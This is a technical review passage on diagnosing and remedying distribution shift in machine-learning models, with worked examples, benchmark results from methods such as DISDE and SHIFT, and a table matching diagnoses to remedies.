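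*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting distribution shift on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using simulated shifts such as added noise and missing examples of one class. Kernel-based two-sample tests lose power when inputs have many dimensions, so most of the methods first reduced each image to fewer dimensions. Testing the outputs of a network already trained to predict the labels worked best.

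A test that compares a network's outputs between environments can miss a harmful shift. In the digits that Ahuja and colleagues selected, half the pictures are green in both the training and the test environment. A network that used only colour would produce the same mix of outputs in both, so the test would detect no shift while the error rose from 10% to 90%. Although Rabanser and colleagues expect such cases to be extremely rare unless someone constructs them on purpose, a strong shortcut makes them more likely.

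Tests on inputs also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as new colours for a model that relies on shape. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) try to detect only harmful shifts in data given to networks that learn from millions of synthetic tables and then take a labelled dataset as part of their input. Their method briefly retrains the last part of such a network to change its predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on some labelled source examples. Doing both is hard when the batch resembles the source, so the method raises an alarm if the network does both unusually easily. Across 14 datasets, it detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 alternatives and handled harmless ones better. But the supporting theorem covers only severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

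One can also label a few target examples. Rabanser and colleagues suggest choosing those that the source-versus-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. This shows where the model fails but can overstate its average error on the target. In the y = x² example, this method would select inputs with x = 2, where the straight line has a squared error of 0.90, compared with an average of 0.488 over the whole target.

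If an assumption has to replace the missing labels, the answer depends on the assumption. Suppose a filter flags 90% of spam and 10% of wanted mail. It used to flag half of all mail, because half was spam, but now it flags 18%.

- Under label shift, the share of spam s has to satisfy 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.18, so 10% of mail is now spam. Kimura and Hino describe a method by Lipton and colleagues that solves the same kind of equation for any number of classes.
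- Under covariate shift, with the flag as the only input, a flagged email is still spam with probability 0.9 and an unflagged one with probability 0.1. About 24% of mail is then spam.

The unlabelled data fit both answers equally well.

### Comparing weighted and true target error

With some target labels, one can test the covariate-shift assumption. If the assumption holds and the source covers the target inputs, the importance-weighted source error equals the target error. The test compares the trained model's error on held-out source examples, the same error weighted by w(x), and its error on labelled target examples.

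| Model and shift | Source error | Weighted source error | True target error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line fitted to y = x² | 0.189 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Colour rule, noise-free labels | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Colour rule, 25% label noise | 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.90 |

The error is the mean squared error for the line and the share of wrong predictions for the colour rule. In both colour examples, agreement between colour and label falls from 90% to 10%.

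With noisy labels, the change in p(x) explains only 0.086 of the 0.80 increase in error, and the change in p(y|x) explains the rest. With noise-free labels, the weighted error matches the target error, so the check correctly finds covariate shift. It gives the same result for the straight line, which uses no spurious feature, as for a rule that uses only a spurious feature, so it can identify what changed in the data but not which features the model used.

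A mismatch can occur even if p(y|x) has not changed, because the weighted error may be inaccurate. With 1,000 source pictures and noise-free labels, the weighted error of the colour rule has a standard error of about 0.085, even if the weights are exact. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples reduces this to about 0.01 here.

Missing support can also cause a mismatch. If y = x² everywhere but the source contains only x = 0 and x = 1, the line y = x fits the source perfectly and its weighted error is zero. If the target still has x = 2 with probability 0.45, the line's target error is 1.8. This mismatch looks like conditional shift, although the relationship between x and y is the same in the source and the target. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) can make this mistake with credit-risk models, because it tests whether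 a changed mix of customers and then covariate shift can explain a fall in performance, and attributes whatever remains to degradation of the model.

A match can be misleading too, since changes in p(y|x) may raise the error on some inputs and lower it on others.

#### Testing the labels without a model

In the single-author preprint *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) compares the source and target datasets directly, using two classifiers that predict which dataset an example comes from. One uses only x, and the other uses both x and y. If adding the label y improves the prediction, p(y|x) has changed.

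How much an example helps identify which dataset it came from can be measured in bits, where one bit identifies the dataset with certainty. Between the 90% training environment and the test environment of the original Coloured MNIST, the picture provides 0.12 bits and the label adds 0.41. In the selected digits, the picture provides the same total of 0.53 bits by itself, because the noise-free labels make the whole difference between the datasets visible in the inputs.

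This method doesn't require evaluating a predictor on unfamiliar inputs, but it does require the datasets to overlap. If the picture alone identifies the dataset, the label adds no further information about which dataset it is, even if every label has changed. Oda therefore treats a small value as inconclusive when the inputs are easy to tell apart.

### Changing one feature at a time

One can test whether a model uses a feature, without any labels, by changing only that feature and checking whether the predictions change. Swapping red and green in every digit would reverse all the predictions of a colour rule and none of those of a shape rule, with or without label noise. For a driving policy, one could change the record of the previous action but keep the camera image.

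If changing a feature changes the model's predictions, the model uses that feature, but the feature may not be spurious. For example, turning a three into an eight should also change the prediction. Showing that a feature is spurious requires separate evidence that its relation to the label is unstable, such as the probability of label 1 for green pictures falling from 0.9 to 0.1.

The edit itself can also disturb a model, as the brighter line did in Nagarajan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pictures. Using values that occur in the source data and including a control makes the test safer. For a photograph of a cow, one could replace the grass with different grass as a control, then with sand. If both edits change the prediction equally often, the editing is probably responsible. If only the sand changes it, the model probably relies on the background.

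To find out whether the feature explains a particular failure, one can change it back in the misclassified target examples. A colour rule that misclassifies a red seven classifies it correctly once it is recoloured green. If this corrects most of the errors, the shortcut accounts for most of the failure.

A negative result rules out only the feature that the researcher tested. Few people would think to test the difference between the blue and green channels, which may have misled the network on Nagarajan and colleagues' tinted images of cats and dogs. Changing one column in a table of personal data can also create impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

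### Refitting the model

If no shortcut explains the failure, refitting the model on target data, or on source and target data together, can help separate missing data from misspecification. In the y = x² example, no straight line fits both distributions well, however many examples there are. A quadratic does, so the problem is the model class. If the original model had been a quadratic with a poor estimate at x = 2, adding target examples would have fixed it without changing the model class.

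If even a flexible model with plenty of data cannot fit both distributions, p(y|x) has probably changed. For example, no function of a flat's size and street can predict its price correctly both before and after a housing boom.

The comparison should include a model trained on the same number of additional source examples, since any extra data might have helped. An improvement with the new data does not rule out a shortcut, because that data would also discourage the colour rule. Colour agrees with the label only half the time in an equal mix of the selected digits from the 90% environment and the test environment. The feature test therefore has to use the original model.

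In their WhyShift benchmark, Liu and colleagues measure the gap between source and target training by the *relative regret*:

(target error of the source-trained model) / (lowest target error in the same model class) − 1

For the straight line this is 0.488/0.189 − 1, or about 1.6, although p(y|x) is the same in both distributions. A large value is therefore clear evidence of conditional shift only if the model class is flexible and the source contains enough of the relevant inputs. Oda found a related problem with a score computed by training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other. As the two datasets' inputs became less alike, the score rose from 0.001 to 0.346, even though the relation between inputs and label stayed the same.

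### Dividing a fall in performance between causes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, extend the weighted-error check to distributions that overlap only partly. Their method, DISDE, compares labels only on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions. It does this with an artificial *shared distribution*:

s(x) ∝ p_source(x) p_target(x) / (p_source(x) + p_target(x))

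Let R_source(x) and R_target(x) be the model's expected loss at x under the source and target labels. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

- moving from source to shared inputs: E_s[R_source] − E_source[R_source]
- changing the labels on shared inputs: E_s[R_target − R_source]
- moving from shared to target inputs: E_target[R_target] − E_s[R_target]

To estimate them, one trains a classifier to distinguish source examples from target examples, using equal numbers of each. Each source example is then weighted in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target example in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from the source. These probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the method avoids the very large weights that full importance weighting can produce. It requires only enough labelled target examples to evaluate a model, not the larger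 number needed to train one.

The next table applies the formulas to the earlier examples.

| Model and shift | Source to shared inputs | Change in p(y\|x) | Shared to target inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line fitted to y = x² | 0.111 | 0 | 0.187 |
| Colour rule, noise-free labels | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Colour rule, 25% label noise | 0.043 | 0.714 | 0.043 |
| Line y = x, no source examples at x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.800 |

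In the last row, DISDE attributes the whole increase to inputs that the source lacks, whereas the weighted-error check would have suggested conditional shift. But DISDE would make the same attribution even if the labels at x = 2 had changed, because the source has no labels there for comparison.

#### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They constructed each shift, so they knew the cause in advance. The table gives the three terms in percentage points, and the target accuracy before and after a matching repair.

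| Training data and target | Source to shared inputs | Change in p(y\|x) | Shared to target inputs | Repair | Target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Virginia without education data, used in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25, used on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on more people of all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, used on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

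DISDE identified the kind of shift correctly in all three cases but was a less precise guide to the repair. Cai and colleagues say a large third term suggests collecting new data, yet reweighting was enough in the last row. They caution that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, and they do not explain why reweighting gave higher accuracy than training on more people of all ages.

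The method also works with a feature z in place of x. In the selected digits, with colour as z, the middle term accounts for the entire 0.80 increase, because the mix of colours stays the same but the colour rule's error given colour rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This version can help find unstable features.

Cai and colleagues split a network's loss of accuracy on FMoW satellite images into two parts, one from changes in the distribution of its learned features and one from changes in the relation between those features and the label. With empirical risk minimization (ERM), the first part accounted for the whole drop of about 7.4 points. DANN, which makes learned features similar in source and target, reduced the first part to 1.7 points, but the second part rose to 5.3 points, so DANN was no more accurate on the target.

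DISDE compares two distributions at a time and requires some overlap between them. It also works only for average losses, not for measures such as the error of the worst group. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) adapts the shared distribution to compare real consumers with language models that imitate them in surveys.

#### Which people and which variables

Average accuracy can hide a large fall in accuracy for some people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that tests whether covariate or conditional shift has caused an unacceptable fall in accuracy in any sufficiently large subgroup. The user decides in advance what counts as large and unacceptable. If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, it looks for a small set of variables that could explain the fall.

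In one simulation, a variable shifted slightly but affected neither the label nor the model's predictions. Three standard tests flagged it, but SHIFT did not. In a model of public health insurance trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana, SHIFT found both kinds of shift and pointed to demographic variables. Singh and colleagues then updated the model only for the affected subgroup, which raised its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by risk, from 69.2 to 74.8. Retraining for everyone raised it to 73.0. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

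Their other case was a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. It was less accurate at a second hospital, and SHIFT linked both kinds of shift to the recorded number of emergency visits. The two hospitals turned out to extract this number from their records differently, so the right remedy was to correct the data rather than change the training method. After Singh and colleagues corrected the difference, covariate shift no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup.

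A shift in the recorded inputs can come from a changed population or from faulty data processing, and the two can affect a model differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of separating these sources. On real datasets with simulated faults, separating them generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

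Other methods divide the fall in performance more finely. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) separates baseline variables from variables that depend on them, then estimates how much each one contributes. *Why did the Model Fail?* attributes a fall to several simultaneous shifts, but Singh and colleagues point out that it requires a known causal graph, a map of which variables affect which.

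To find where p(y|x) has changed, Liu and colleagues train one model on source labels and another on target labels, both weighted towards the shared distribution. They then fit a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The tree's branches describe the groups where the models disagree most. The researchers used these groups to choose where to collect new labels in Puerto Rico.

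A deployed model needs repeated checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average loss over time and triggers an alarm if the loss rises too far above the source level, while limiting the rate of false alarms. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a monitor by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild covariate shift and classifies harmful shifts as conditional shift or extreme covariate shift.

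### Choosing a remedy

Some remedies work for both failures. *Targeted augmentation* changes training examples to resemble the expected shift while keeping their labels correct. Giving each digit a random colour would make colour useless as a shortcut and prepare the network for unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape. The method requires knowing which changes preserve the label, and random colours worsened performance on Wiles and colleagues' tissue images. In the braking example, creating motorway data by raising the speeds would require knowing the new braking distances.

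*Test-time adaptation* changes a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. One form recomputes the averages that a network uses to normalise its inputs or internal values. Suppose a feature is 0.5 or 1.5 in class 1 and −0.5 or −1.5 in class 0, with all four values equally common, and the model predicts class 1 if the feature is above its average. If a faulty camera lowers every value by 3, the old average of zero puts every example in class 0, and recomputing the average corrects all the errors. But if the camera works and 90% of new examples belong to class 1, the average rises to 0.8. The adapted model then misclassifies every class 1 example with a value of 0.5, which is 45% of the data, whereas the original model would make no errors.

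Another form adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. This is unlikely to correct a shortcut, because predictions based on colour can be just as confident when they are wrong.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a related network for tabular data, prepares for shifts by training on synthetic data whose rules change over time. Nguyen and colleagues recently found that on every dataset with a harmful shift, the shift still harmed this network, and that it did worse than the standard version on PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. It adapts during pretraining rather than at test time, but it too depends on the shift being the kind its designers expected. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running a detector before any such adaptation.

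Balancing normally requires group labels. The survey of distribution shift and AI safety by Liu and colleagues describes an alternative called Just Train Twice. This method trains a simple model, then trains the final model with more weight on the examples the simple one misclassified. If the simple model relies on a shortcut, those examples are mostly the ones that contradict the shortcut. However, mislabelled examples also get more weight.

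| Finding | Remedy | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A variable has a different meaning or a recording fault | Repair the data processing | Someone can trace the fault |
| Weighted and target errors match, and a richer model fits both distributions | Richer model | Enough source data wherever the target has inputs |
| The same, but the model has to stay simple | Importance weighting | Stable p(y\|x), adequate overlap and effective sample size |
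| Errors occur on inputs that the source lacks or rarely contains | New labelled data for those inputs | People can collect and label them |
| The inputs differ by a known change, such as lighting or colour | Targeted augmentation | The change preserves the label and resembles the real shift |
| The inputs differ by a simple distortion, and no labels are available | Test-time adaptation | A similar mix of classes and a distortion the method can correct |
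| Predictions follow an unstable feature, and its groups are known | Balancing the groups | The source contains examples that contradict the shortcut |
| Predictions follow an unstable feature, and there are several environments | Invariance methods such as IRM | The feature's relation to the label differs enough between environments, and a stable predictor exists in the model class |
| p(y\|x) has changed on shared inputs, and no stable predictor is accurate enough | Target labels or a missing input | The new input makes the relation stable, or there are enough labels to refit |
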